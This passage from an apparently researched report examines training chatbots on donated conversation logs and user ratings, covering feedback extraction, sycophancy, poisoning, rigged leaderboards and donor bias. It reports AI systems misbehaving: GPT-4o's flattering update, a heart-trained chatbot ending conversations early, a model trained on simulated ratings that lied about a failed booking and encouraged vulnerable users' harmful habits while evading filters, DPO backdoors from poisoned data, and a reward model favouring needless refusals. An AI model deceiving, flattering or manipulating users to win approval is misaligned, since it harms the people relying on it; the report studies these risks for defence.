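Most of the improvement occurs without complaints or profiles. Adding the complaint raises scores by 5.7 points with the simulated users but by about one point or less on the general benchmarks, perhaps because complaints mainly contain information about particular people and situations. The guided model reached 54.9% with the simulated users when it also received their profiles at the time of answering.

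These figures warrant caution. An AI model inferred the profiles for both training and testing, so both could share its misreadings. Ten recruited people preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, but they weren't the users whose conversations they judged, and they didn't compare RLHI with the versions that lacked complaints or profiles. Also, to avoid training on OpenAI's output, Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies in the logs with new ones from Llama, so a complaint about ChatGPT's letter could end up attached to a Llama letter that didn't have the same fault.

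### Why the counts of feedback differ

Jin and colleagues found feedback in 26.5% of user messages in WildChat, and praise in another 1.25%. Peng and colleagues found feedback, including praise, in only 18% of follow-up messages in a later version of the same collection. The gap is wider when both are measured as a share of follow-up messages, because Jin and colleagues also counted the 27% of user messages that open a conversation and so can't be reactions to anything. Without those, their 26.5% becomes about 36%.

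The studies' definitions explain more. Jin and colleagues counted any revised version of the same request as feedback, and they gave their classifier the user's two requests without the chatbot's reply. In one of their examples, a user received 20 themes for a summer camp and then asked for 20 more, adding "make them creative". This user may have disliked the first 20 or just wanted a longer list. Peng and colleagues gave their labeller the reply too, and told it to choose neutral unless the evidence was strong.

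Even feedback that passes the stricter test is often hard to use. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) had an AI annotator check whether feedback in Peng and colleagues' dataset was relevant to the reply, identified a problem, was specific and could be acted on. The feedback met all four conditions in 50.4% of tasks, compared with 97.0% for feedback written by a simulated user. Experiments with simulated users are therefore likely to overstate how useful donated logs are.

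### Using the complaint without a separate writer

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on pairs of replies, one rejected and one chosen. The rejected reply is one that a real user complained about. The model in training writes the chosen reply after receiving the complaint and an instruction to improve, and it writes a new one in each round, so the chosen reply can improve while the rejected one stays the same. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 48.7 to 51.7 after two rounds. A rival method that used replies users had liked as the fixed, chosen side lowered the score to 37.9. Using complaints is convenient for a donation project because they are more plentiful than praise. But the method treats the new reply as better without checking whether it deals with the complaint.

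Kleine Buening and colleagues run the model over the stern letter twice, once with only the tenant's request in the prompt and once with her complaint added, and compare the probability of each word. Suppose "immediately" has a probability of 0.20 without the complaint and 0.02 with it. The logarithm of the ratio is −2.3, so training makes the word less likely at that point in the letter. A word whose probability goes up with the complaint becomes more likely. They use the model being trained to interpret the feedback, and they don't need a new reply, a labeller or a reward model.

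Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% after training on about 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. Training on the same number of random WildChat conversations raised it to 50.7%, but performance on difficult mathematics and coding requests fell slightly. When the user's next message was about something else, it hardly changed the model's probabilities, so the model learned almost nothing from it. This makes the method attractive for donated logs, which will often change subject. However, the gains are small, and the method depends on a model that can already make good use of a complaint.

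The tenant's complaint also shows a problem that rewriting and word-by-word comparison share. A model that learns from it to write friendlier letters may fail the next person with a broken boiler, who may have been without heating for a month and want the stern letter. Li and colleagues' method splits a message into parts, sorts them into "fixes" and "specs", and discards the rest. A fix is something every good answer to the original request would need, such as the right year in a history answer. A spec is a preference among answers that would all have been acceptable. The tenant's wish for a friendly tone is a spec, since she hadn't mentioned her landlord when she first asked. The method uses fixes to change the model's default behaviour and specs to train a second component that decides whether a particular answer needs adjusting.

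Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the parts as fixes, 43% as specs and 38% as neither, so less than a fifth of this feedback justified a change for everyone. Separating fixes from specs seems to help modestly. When Li and colleagues trained another model's default behaviour on both, its AlpacaEval score was 64.6%, compared with 66.4% when they kept the two apart.

### Signals outside the text

How a person reads a chatbot's answer, such as where they stop scrolling, can hint at whether they like it. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers as they asked chatbots about topics of their choice. A reward model that used only the text correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred 55% of the time, little better than chance. A simpler model reached 64% with mouse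 and gaze data. Leaving out the gaze data reduced accuracy less than leaving out the mouse data, partly because people have to move the mouse to scroll through long answers.

The researchers then used the predictions to train eight small chatbots with DPO. Predictions that used mouse data but not gaze raised the quality of answers by 0.35 on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text. The workers' own stated choices raised it by only 0.11, possibly because they lacked a measure of confidence, which the training method could use. I would not make too much of this ranking, because an AI judge gave the scores and 27 people had completed 80% of the tasks. Existing chat logs contain no mouse movements. A browser extension could record them, but Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track people without consent.

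### What does the human signal add?

AI models are so involved in these methods that the human contribution can be hard to identify. Peng and colleagues instructed their labelling model to judge users' satisfaction from their messages, but when a message was unclear, the model could also use the quality of the chatbot's answer to label it positive or negative. An unknown share of the 186,000 labels may therefore reflect the model's assessment of the answer rather than the user's. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, used a different model to label reactions from the same dataset. That model classified about half of them as unclear, and its labels for the rest matched the originals 81% of the time.

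RLHI depends heavily on filtering the rewrites it makes in response to users' complaints. Jin and colleagues used a reward model trained on other people's preferences to score the rewrites, and discarded any that scored below the original reply. They also discarded pairs that failed other quality tests. Without these filters, training on the rewrites improved the result with simulated users by only 2.5 points.

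Some comparisons isolate part of what users contribute. The best estimate is the 5.7-point gap between guided and unguided rewrites, since the same model wrote both. But the unguided version lacked the original reply as well as the complaint, and having a draft to revise may help by itself. Shi and colleagues compared WildFeedback with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 supplies all the judgements. With GPT-4 writing the replies in both cases, WildFeedback gave the better AlpacaEval score for two models, by about two points, and the worse score for a third, by about one. The two datasets also contain different requests, so the complaints may not have caused either result.

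In the same work, Shi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose between an ordinary reply and one written to suit the user. It often chose the ordinary one, but when given a summary of what the user wanted, it usually chose the tailored one. Without such a summary, an AI judge would have had no basis for marking down the stern letter.

A simple experiment would settle how much users' reactions add. Someone could have the same AI model label the replies in Peng and colleagues' dataset without seeing the reactions, train a second reward model on those labels, and compare it with the first. Peng and colleagues don't report such a test. Until someone runs it, the evidence favours the modest claim that people add most when they reveal something about their situation that the chatbot couldn't have known, and that AI models can do much of the rest of the labelling. It is also uncertain how much today's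 best open models would benefit. The chatbots in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and many of the complaints concern mistakes by GPT-3.5 and early versions of GPT-4 that newer models no longer make. New donations would at least contain complaints about current models.

### Tasks more than values

Most of this feedback is about completing tasks. Li and colleagues report that 22.6% of tasks in Peng and colleagues' dataset involve code, 17.4% are questions seeking information and 13.6% are requests to edit or transform a text. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that creative writing and editing make up 15% to 22% of conversations in WildChat as a whole, depending on how active the users are, and programming makes up 13% to 16%.

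Politics appears in 3.3% of WildChat conversations and 3.9% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, according to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In WildChat, 95% of the political messages are practical, such as requests for information or help with a document. Only about 4% express an opinion, argue or try to mobilise people, so a complaint about a political essay is more likely to be about its length than its politics.

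Personal advice is a better place to look for moral disagreement. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) examined 10,000 opening requests from WildChat and found that only a small share asked for personal advice, but about one in four of those involved a conflict between values, such as one between a career and a duty to family. The count covers only first messages, so it misses conflicts that emerge later. It also doesn't show how people think a chatbot should handle these dilemmas. To learn that, a project would probably have to ask donors for those conversations in particular, and for their views on the answers.

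## When does user feedback mislead the model?

Suppose a tenant's boiler has been broken for a month, and she asks a chatbot whether she can stop paying rent until someone repairs it. In many places withholding rent can get a tenant evicted, so a good answer would warn her. She might give the warning a thumbs-down and prefer a chatbot that told her to go ahead. Her rating would be sincere, but a model that learned from it would give the next tenant worse advice.

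### Misread complaints and misplaced praise

Some errors arise before training, because programs often misinterpret what users write. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, then gave GPT-4o-mini the same task. It detected 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. With an earlier prompt from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, it detected 27%.

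GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and larger models probably do better. Peng and colleagues found little noise in a sample of 100 examples labelled by gpt-oss-120b, though their check couldn't detect feedback the model had missed. For a donation project, an invented complaint is worse than a missed one, because it teaches the model being trained that a good answer was bad, while a missed complaint only wastes a donation.

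Praise can mislead even when the program identifies it correctly. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random requests. When they read examples, they saw users praising the chatbot for answering improper requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these users were trying to persuade the chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and they used praise to encourage it. In WildChat, however, the requests that led to praise were the best written on average, so much of the praise there may have been deserved.

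The researchers therefore focused on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 requests, with or without the user's complaint about the old answer, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models to imitate the new answers. The table gives the scores for answers to WildChat requests. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, while WildBench requests are longer and more detailed.

| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
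|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that drew complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised scores on MT-Bench and lowered them on WildBench. With requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, Vicuna improved slightly on MT-Bench and Mistral didn't improve, while scores on WildBench still fell. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench users already say exactly what they want, and a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows explicit instructions less closely. A model that learned from the tenant to soften letters might soften one for a user who had asked for a formal notice. This is a reason to separate corrections that apply to everyone from personal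 preferences, as Li and colleagues do.

Users also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b look for such complaints, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data for their reward model, WildReward. When they trained the 4-billion-parameter version without these corrections, its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on harmful requests, where it should prefer the refusal, but rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless requests, where it should prefer the answer.

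A reward model that always preferred an answer to a refusal would score 0% on harmful requests and 100% on harmless ones, and the uncorrected version had moved a long way towards that. The correction works, but it makes WildReward prefer a needless refusal in 28% of the harmless cases. The balance also seems unstable. Leaving out the extra positive labels found among neutral messages, which have no obvious connection with refusals, lowered accuracy on harmful requests to 68.3%. A project that publishes a reward model would therefore need to test it on both kinds of request. It would also have to decide who judges whether a refusal was justified, which in this case was gpt-oss-120b rather than the users.

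### Approval without benefit

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and because several things changed at once, it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

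OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the company judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also just added to the training, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to look good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users liked it. It then promised to add such tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the numbers look good. A developer who trains on donated ratings needs a similar check that doesn't depend on ratings. It is hard to say how well OpenAI's promises worked, but reducing sycophancy was still one aim of Project Lily in September 2026.

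Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart to a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. To measure the trade-off between these goals, Meta gave the hearts three different weights, which produced three chatbots, and randomly assigned users to them. Each chatbot answered at least a million requests.

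| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. As a result, the chatbot trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Both chatbots trained on hearts were also more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may be especially open to a warm tone.

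The reward model for hearts also marked down justified refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter these cases out with a small safety classifier, but it made little difference. The correction in WildReward worked better, perhaps because Peng and colleagues used a much larger model and had the users' written complaints to go on. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward instead of the filter. Their most useful remedy was to give hearts a low weight. At a weight of 0.1, they saw no repetitive goodbyes, though helpfulness and safety scores still slipped a little. Donated ratings would probably also be safer as one reward among several than as the only one.

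### Learning to manipulate

Some users may reward a chatbot for behavior much worse than cheerfulness. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had language models play the users in four settings, including a therapy-like conversation and a travel booking. They repeatedly had the chatbot, Llama 3 8B, talk to these simulated users, then trained it on the users' good or bad ratings.

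In the booking setting, the booking tool failed, and the simulated users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted this, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy setting, users who wanted to return to a harmful habit gave good ratings for encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. When the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users respond this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from a description of their character and to encourage only them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family also learned harmful behaviour in these settings.

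The researchers wrote the weaknesses into the simulated users, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. It does show that a small minority may be enough. It also casts doubt on two obvious remedies:

- Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
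- Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

The manipulative chatbots often scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference at all.

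A project that collects donations once and publishes them is less exposed to this problem than a company that retrains on new ratings every week. The simulated chatbot could try a lie, get a good rating and lie more in the next round. A fixed set of logs has ratings only for replies that had already been written. But if a developer trains a reward model on the logs, the chatbot can be trained towards new replies that would have pleased the donors, which brings back some of the risk.

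### How much people favour agreement

Real preference data favours agreement less than these simulations assume. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how far each reply in three datasets sided with the user. People chose the more agreeable reply in a larger share of comparisons than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers judged replies for Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries compared replies. In all three datasets, the most common result was that the two replies were equally agreeable.

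Much of the preference for agreeable replies is harmless, because the user was right. It is more worrying for data donation when the user is wrong. When users made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, as donors would. The result is consistent with people being worse judges of answers to their own questions, but it doesn't prove this, because the two datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions.

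Training can enlarge a modest preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that the direction of the change depends on the covariance between agreement and reward across the replies that the model would write before this training. If each reply either endorses the user's belief or doesn't, the covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov} = p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{endorse}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\big)$$

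where $p$ is the share of replies that endorse the belief, and the two $\bar r$ terms are the average rewards of replies that do and don't. Suppose the model endorses the tenant's plan to withhold rent in 20% of its replies, and these earn an average reward of 1.5, compared with 1.0 for the rest. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.08. Because it is positive, training initially makes endorsement more common, even if the single best-scoring reply is a warning. If the averages were equal, the initial push would be zero.

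Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop it from increasing. To apply such a penalty well, a developer has to distinguish flattery from deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built their grader to do this, and it matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples. They also suggest recruiting a more representative group of people to give the judgements, and rebalancing the data so that agreement doesn't earn the most reward where users most need correcting. They base both suggestions on differences between the datasets, and both still need to be tested in training.

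Even perfect ratings might not remove all flattery. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites conflicting evidence on whether models already flatter users after pre-training. Information about the user can also make flattery worse. In tests on 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user's profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Developers who train with such profiles, as Jin and colleagues do, should check whether the model has become more willing to agree with mistakes.

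A simpler remedy would be to ask for feedback later. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A donation project could ask the tenant after a few months whether the advice about her rent had turned out well. Fewer donors would reply, but their answers would better measure whether the advice helped them.

### False contributions

Anyone can join an open donation scheme, including people who donate false data to damage the model or plant a hidden behaviour in it. Researchers call this poisoning, and experiments suggest that it takes little data. *SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which false examples making up 0.5% of the preference data were enough to give a model trained with DPO a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. In another 2024 study it cites, reversing 0.3% of the labels manipulated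 the model and got past conventional defences.

More recent experiments found similar figures in related systems. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports successful attacks with 2% false data on four models that handle images and text, and the larger models were not consistently safer. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) steered a recommendation system with false user activity that made up less than 1% of the total.

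In a dataset of 10,000 donated pairs, 0.5% is 50. The average InVivoGPT participant donated several times that many conversations, so one dishonest donor could supply enough false pairs to mislead the model without donating an unusual amount. Honest mistakes can add up on the same scale, as the wrong labels for refusals did in WildReward's data.

Still, these percentages apply to skilled attackers in favourable conditions. *RLHFPoison* (2023), for example, assumed an attacker with access to the whole dataset, and its experiments used models of at most 13 billion parameters. A public donation project would give attackers some of that access, because they could study earlier releases. It would probably take far more careless or mischievous donors to do as much harm.

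An ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the damage from poisoned data. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), poisoned reward models did about as well as clean ones on normal comparisons. The models in *DPOison-VL* also kept most of their general ability. A project therefore can't rely on a good benchmark score as evidence that its data is clean.

Filters offer partial protection. *RLHFPoison* tested only a basic filter, based on each example's training loss, and called defence a challenging research problem. *SAFER* lists newer filters that use rules of thumb or compare the judgements of several models. Such filters can detect plainly wrong answers but are less reliable with unusual preferences. If a donor prefers the stern letter, neither a program nor a human reviewer can tell whether she is lying or needs that tone to deal with a difficult landlord.

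Having several volunteers rate the same answer can expose a false rating when the others can check the facts, such as a date in a history answer. It helps less with a tenant's letter about her landlord, because only she knew the facts.

Limiting how much each person can donate doesn't require judging the content. If the project with 10,000 pairs accepted no more than five from each person, an attacker would need ten accounts to supply 50. The limit would also be consistent with Peng and colleagues' finding that data from more users produces a better reward model. How well the limit works depends on how hard it is to open extra accounts. ShareLM doesn't require an account, which is good for privacy but would make such a limit easy to evade.

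### Rigged votes

The best tests of account limits come from public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to visitors' votes, and a high rank is valuable publicity. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that roughly a thousand false votes could shift a model's position among the leaders. Min, Pang and colleagues found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) that hundreds of false votes could improve a model's rank. Both teams worked offline, adding simulated votes to records of about 1.7 million real ones. When the first team published its results, Chatbot Arena knew of no attempt to rig the ranking.

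The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and some detection of suspicious users. The first team worked with the site's operators on further defences, including a login. A login means each extra account takes some effort to create, but the researchers warn that people may behave differently when they are no longer anonymous.

They also tested a statistical check that compares each user's votes with normal voting patterns. In simulations, it caught crude manipulation but missed users who voted like everyone else most of the time. Publishing slightly altered rankings made those users easier to catch but made the leaderboard less accurate. The team concluded that defences can make rigging much more expensive but can't rule it out, since a wealthy attacker could hire real people. Min and colleagues also evaluated several defences and concluded that stronger ones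 were needed.

A few votes can change a ranking even without an attacker. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, found that removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes swapped the first and second models. Both leaders were versions of GPT-4, and in each removed vote one of them had lost to a model ranked below fortieth. Two votes were enough because the leaders were almost level and the researchers searched for the most influential votes. On MT-Bench, which uses expert judges and carefully written questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

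A trained model is unlikely to depend on two ratings in this way, since training doesn't have to pick a winner between near-equals. But a donation project could use the search. It took less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes, and it identifies the votes behind a change, so a person can read them before the project publishes a ranking. Huang and colleagues also recommend asking voters how confident they are. Neither measure would help much against a large group of false donors who agreed with one another, because none of their ratings would have to be influential on its own.

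## Whom do the donors represent?

Donated data can mislead a developer even if every donor is honest, because donors may want different things from the people who will use the model. The tenant's boiler letter reaches a public dataset only if she uses a chatbot, hears about the donation scheme, agrees to it and follows through, and leaves that conversation in when she reviews her chats. Each of these steps favours some people or conversations over others.

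### Where people drop out

Only chatbot users can donate, and most people don't use chatbots. Karnam and colleagues cite an OpenAI study estimating that 10% of the world's population used ChatGPT in July 2025. Even if all of them had donated, the data would have contained nothing from the other 90%.

Who hears about a scheme depends on where its organisers advertise, as OpenAssistant's large share of Spanish text showed. Paid studies mostly reach people who already do small jobs online. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (2026), which uses the histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, calls the people who donated them a convenience sample. The researchers who recruited these donors didn't try to balance the sample by age, gender, education, or urban and rural residence.

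Many people who agree to donate never finish. In *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data* (2024), Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues asked more than 900 German Facebook users to donate two packages of their data. About 80% were willing, but only around a third of those succeeded, so roughly one in four users donated. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), researchers invited 1,590 people to donate their TikTok histories. Of the 430 who signed up, 203 never came back.

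The TikTok researchers attribute this mainly to privacy worries. Keusch (2024), in an overview of earlier studies, instead attributes dropout during the process to a cumbersome procedure that takes some technical skill. The cause affects who ends up donating, because a difficult procedure selects for people who are good with computers, while privacy worries select for people who trust the researchers. A better upload page would help only with the difficulty of the procedure.

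The rate for ChatGPT histories looks similar. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that 767 of 2,884 eligible people, or 27%, donated theirs. When later asked to share their records from Prolific, the paid-study website, 425 of these donors agreed. They had used ChatGPT about as much as the 342 who didn't, with a median of 1.18 messages a day in both groups. That is mildly reassuring, but all 767 had already donated once, so the comparison can't show whether donors resemble the 2,117 people who never did. Results from other platforms are also only a rough guide. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in which both the donation rate and the traits that predicted donation differed by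 platform.

Donors' choice of which conversations to share is the hardest filter to study. If a donor shares her chats about recipes and deletes one about her debts, her age, gender and country stay the same, and nobody looking at the dataset can tell that anything is missing.

### What a million donors are worth

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much these filters can distort an average. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proves that

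$$\bar G_{\text{donors}} - \bar G_{\text{everyone}} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

The left side is the error, which is the average answer among donors minus the average in the whole population they are meant to represent. Here $f$ is the share of the population that donated, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of answers across the population, which measures how much people disagree. The correlation across the population between a person's answer and whether that person donated (1 for yes, 0 for no) is $\rho$, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. It is close to zero if donating has nothing to do with the answer. The equation is exact and needs no assumptions about how people came to donate, but it does require the recorded answers to be true.

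Suppose a chatbot has one billion users and one million of them donate. Users are evenly split on whether a chatbot should write friendly letters unless told otherwise, so $\sigma$ is 0.5. With $f$ at 0.001, the square root is about 31.6. If $\rho$ is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.5, or 0.079. About 58% of donors therefore favour friendly letters, compared with 50% of all users. A developer who mistook the donors for a random sample would report 58% with a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points.

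The same error would be typical of a much smaller random sample, whose size is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{1}{999} \times \frac{1}{0.000025} \approx 40$$

So for this question, the million donors are worth about 40 randomly chosen people.

A correlation of 0.005 can do this, even though it looks too small. When one person in a thousand donates, $\rho$ can't exceed about 0.032 on an evenly split question, and it reaches that only if all the donors give the same answer. In this example, 0.005 means that about 12 in every 10,000 people on one side donate, compared with about 8 on the other. A gap of that size is plausible between, for example, people who enjoy chatting with a chatbot and people who want short answers.

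Researchers can measure $\rho$ in election surveys because the vote later shows the true answer. Meng estimated it at about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump in a large survey before the 2016 US election. At that value, answers from 2.3 million voters would be about as accurate as answers from 400 randomly chosen ones. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, found −0.0030 in the 2024 edition of the survey, even though the pollsters had matched its 60,000 respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. The survey reached between 2 and 6 in every 10,000 voters, a share not far from the one in a thousand above. With $\rho$ at 0.003, data from the million donors would be about as accurate as data from 110 randomly chosen people, and the error would be about 5 points.

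Recruiting more donors may not help. Ten million donors would be worth about 400 people if $\rho$ stayed at 0.005, but if the new donors came through the same channels, with the same imbalance between the two sides, $\rho$ would rise with $f$ and the error would stay at about 8 points. Halving $\rho$ would make the original million worth four times as many people. A project with a fixed budget should therefore probably spend it on reaching people who rarely donate.

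Nobody can calculate $\rho$ from the donations alone, since everyone in the dataset donated. A project could estimate it by asking a small random sample of users some of the same questions. It would need to ask several, because donors might be typical in their taste for short answers and very unusual in their views on religion. *Big data, big problems* (2021) also objects that $\rho$ misses errors other than sampling bias and can't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. For example, if donors lean the same way every month, a sudden rise in their complaints can still reveal that a new model is worse.

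### Who gives chatbot conversations

The chatbot projects that report their contributors' age and gender have attracted mostly young people and men.

| Contributors | Recruited through | Men | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 270 who answered a survey | The project's chat server | 89.1% | Median 26 |
| InVivoGPT, 300 donors | Prolific | 61.0% | 62.7% under 35 |
| Four-country corpus, 1,057 donors analysed | Clickworker | 66.0% | 76.9% under 35 |

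Many ChatGPT users are young. In a 2025 working paper based on OpenAI's own records, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues found that people under 26 sent nearly half of adults' messages. They also found that, by mid-2025, slightly more than half of the users whose names suggested a gender had typically female names. InVivoGPT's surplus of men therefore probably arose in recruitment or refusal, while its shortage of older people may partly reflect who uses ChatGPT. The comparison is less useful for the four-country corpus because women's internet access varies widely between countries.

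The OpenAssistant figures come from a survey that only 2% of the project's volunteers answered. Kilcher and colleagues announced it on the project's chat server, and they warn that active contributors were more likely to respond. Volunteers who ranked a few replies and left may therefore have been more varied than the respondents. But the survey may still describe the dataset fairly well, since a few very active people wrote much of it. About 41% of respondents had never contributed to a community project, so OpenAssistant reached people beyond the usual open-source programmers.

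Age and gender can't show whether donors talk to chatbots differently from non-donors. The best evidence comes from *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025). Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters, and offered them another $20 for their chat histories. Donors had to install a browser extension, export their chats and choose which to share, and 237 people (21%) did so. Because everyone had answered the survey, the researchers could compare donors with non-donors.

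People who had used the site for longer and who told chatbots more about themselves were more likely to donate. Being single raised the odds by about half, with the other measured traits held constant. Heavier use and higher well-being made donation less likely. The researchers' measure of heavy use combines time spent, the number of chatbots a person confides in and how attached they feel. (The paper's text describes donors as heavier users, but its table shows the opposite.)

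These results suggest that training a model on the donated chats would overrepresent personal disclosure and underrepresent the heaviest users. Zhang and colleagues found people seeking emotional or social support in 80% of the donated sessions. The figure for all users could be lower, since donors disclosed more than others, or higher, since some donors may have left out their most painful chats. Donors of ordinary work chats are not necessarily also unhappier than average. In a study of older adults, Keusch et al. (2025) found that people who donated activity data from their smartphones were healthier and more active than the whole sample. People may be more willing to donate data that reflects well on them or comes from a part of life they are used to sharing.

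Entry rules can also make a dataset unusual. InVivoGPT admitted only frequent users, and its conversations average 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in WildChat. The entry rule explains a fairly small part of this gap, since WildChat users who meet the same standard average 2.6 turns. The rest may come from differences between the people or between the two sites. Karnam and colleagues also found that conversations last an average of 16.6 hours in InVivoGPT, including breaks, and 0.4 hours among those frequent WildChat users. People apparently return to old chats in their own accounts but start new ones on a public site. A developer who wants to know how often users correct a chatbot will get very different answers from the two datasets, and neither represents occasional ChatGPT users.

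### A well-measured volunteer sample

UK Biobank, a store of health data and samples from British volunteers, shows how much a very large group of donors can differ from the rest of the population. Between 2006 and 2010 it invited about 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and about half a million (5.5%) took part. Researchers can use Britain's census, health surveys and death records to compare these volunteers with the population, a comparison nobody can yet make for people who donate conversations.

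In 2017, Anna Fry and colleagues compared UK Biobank volunteers with the general population. The volunteers lived in less deprived areas and were less likely to smoke. At ages 70 to 74, their death rate was 46% lower than the general population's for men and 56% lower for women. An estimate of the British death rate at those ages based on UK Biobank would therefore be far too low.

Fry and colleagues argued that the data could still show how a cause such as smoking relates to a disease, since that doesn't require typical volunteers. This is often but not always true. In 2024, Sjoerd van Alten and colleagues compared UK Biobank with census records and found that some relationships were reversed among the volunteers. For example, older volunteers reported better health than younger ones, but in the census, older people reported worse health. Presumably, many older people in poor health hadn't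 volunteered. Donated chats could mislead in the same way. If older users donated only when they were at ease with technology, a developer might wrongly conclude that older people need fewer explanations.

### Correcting the sample afterwards

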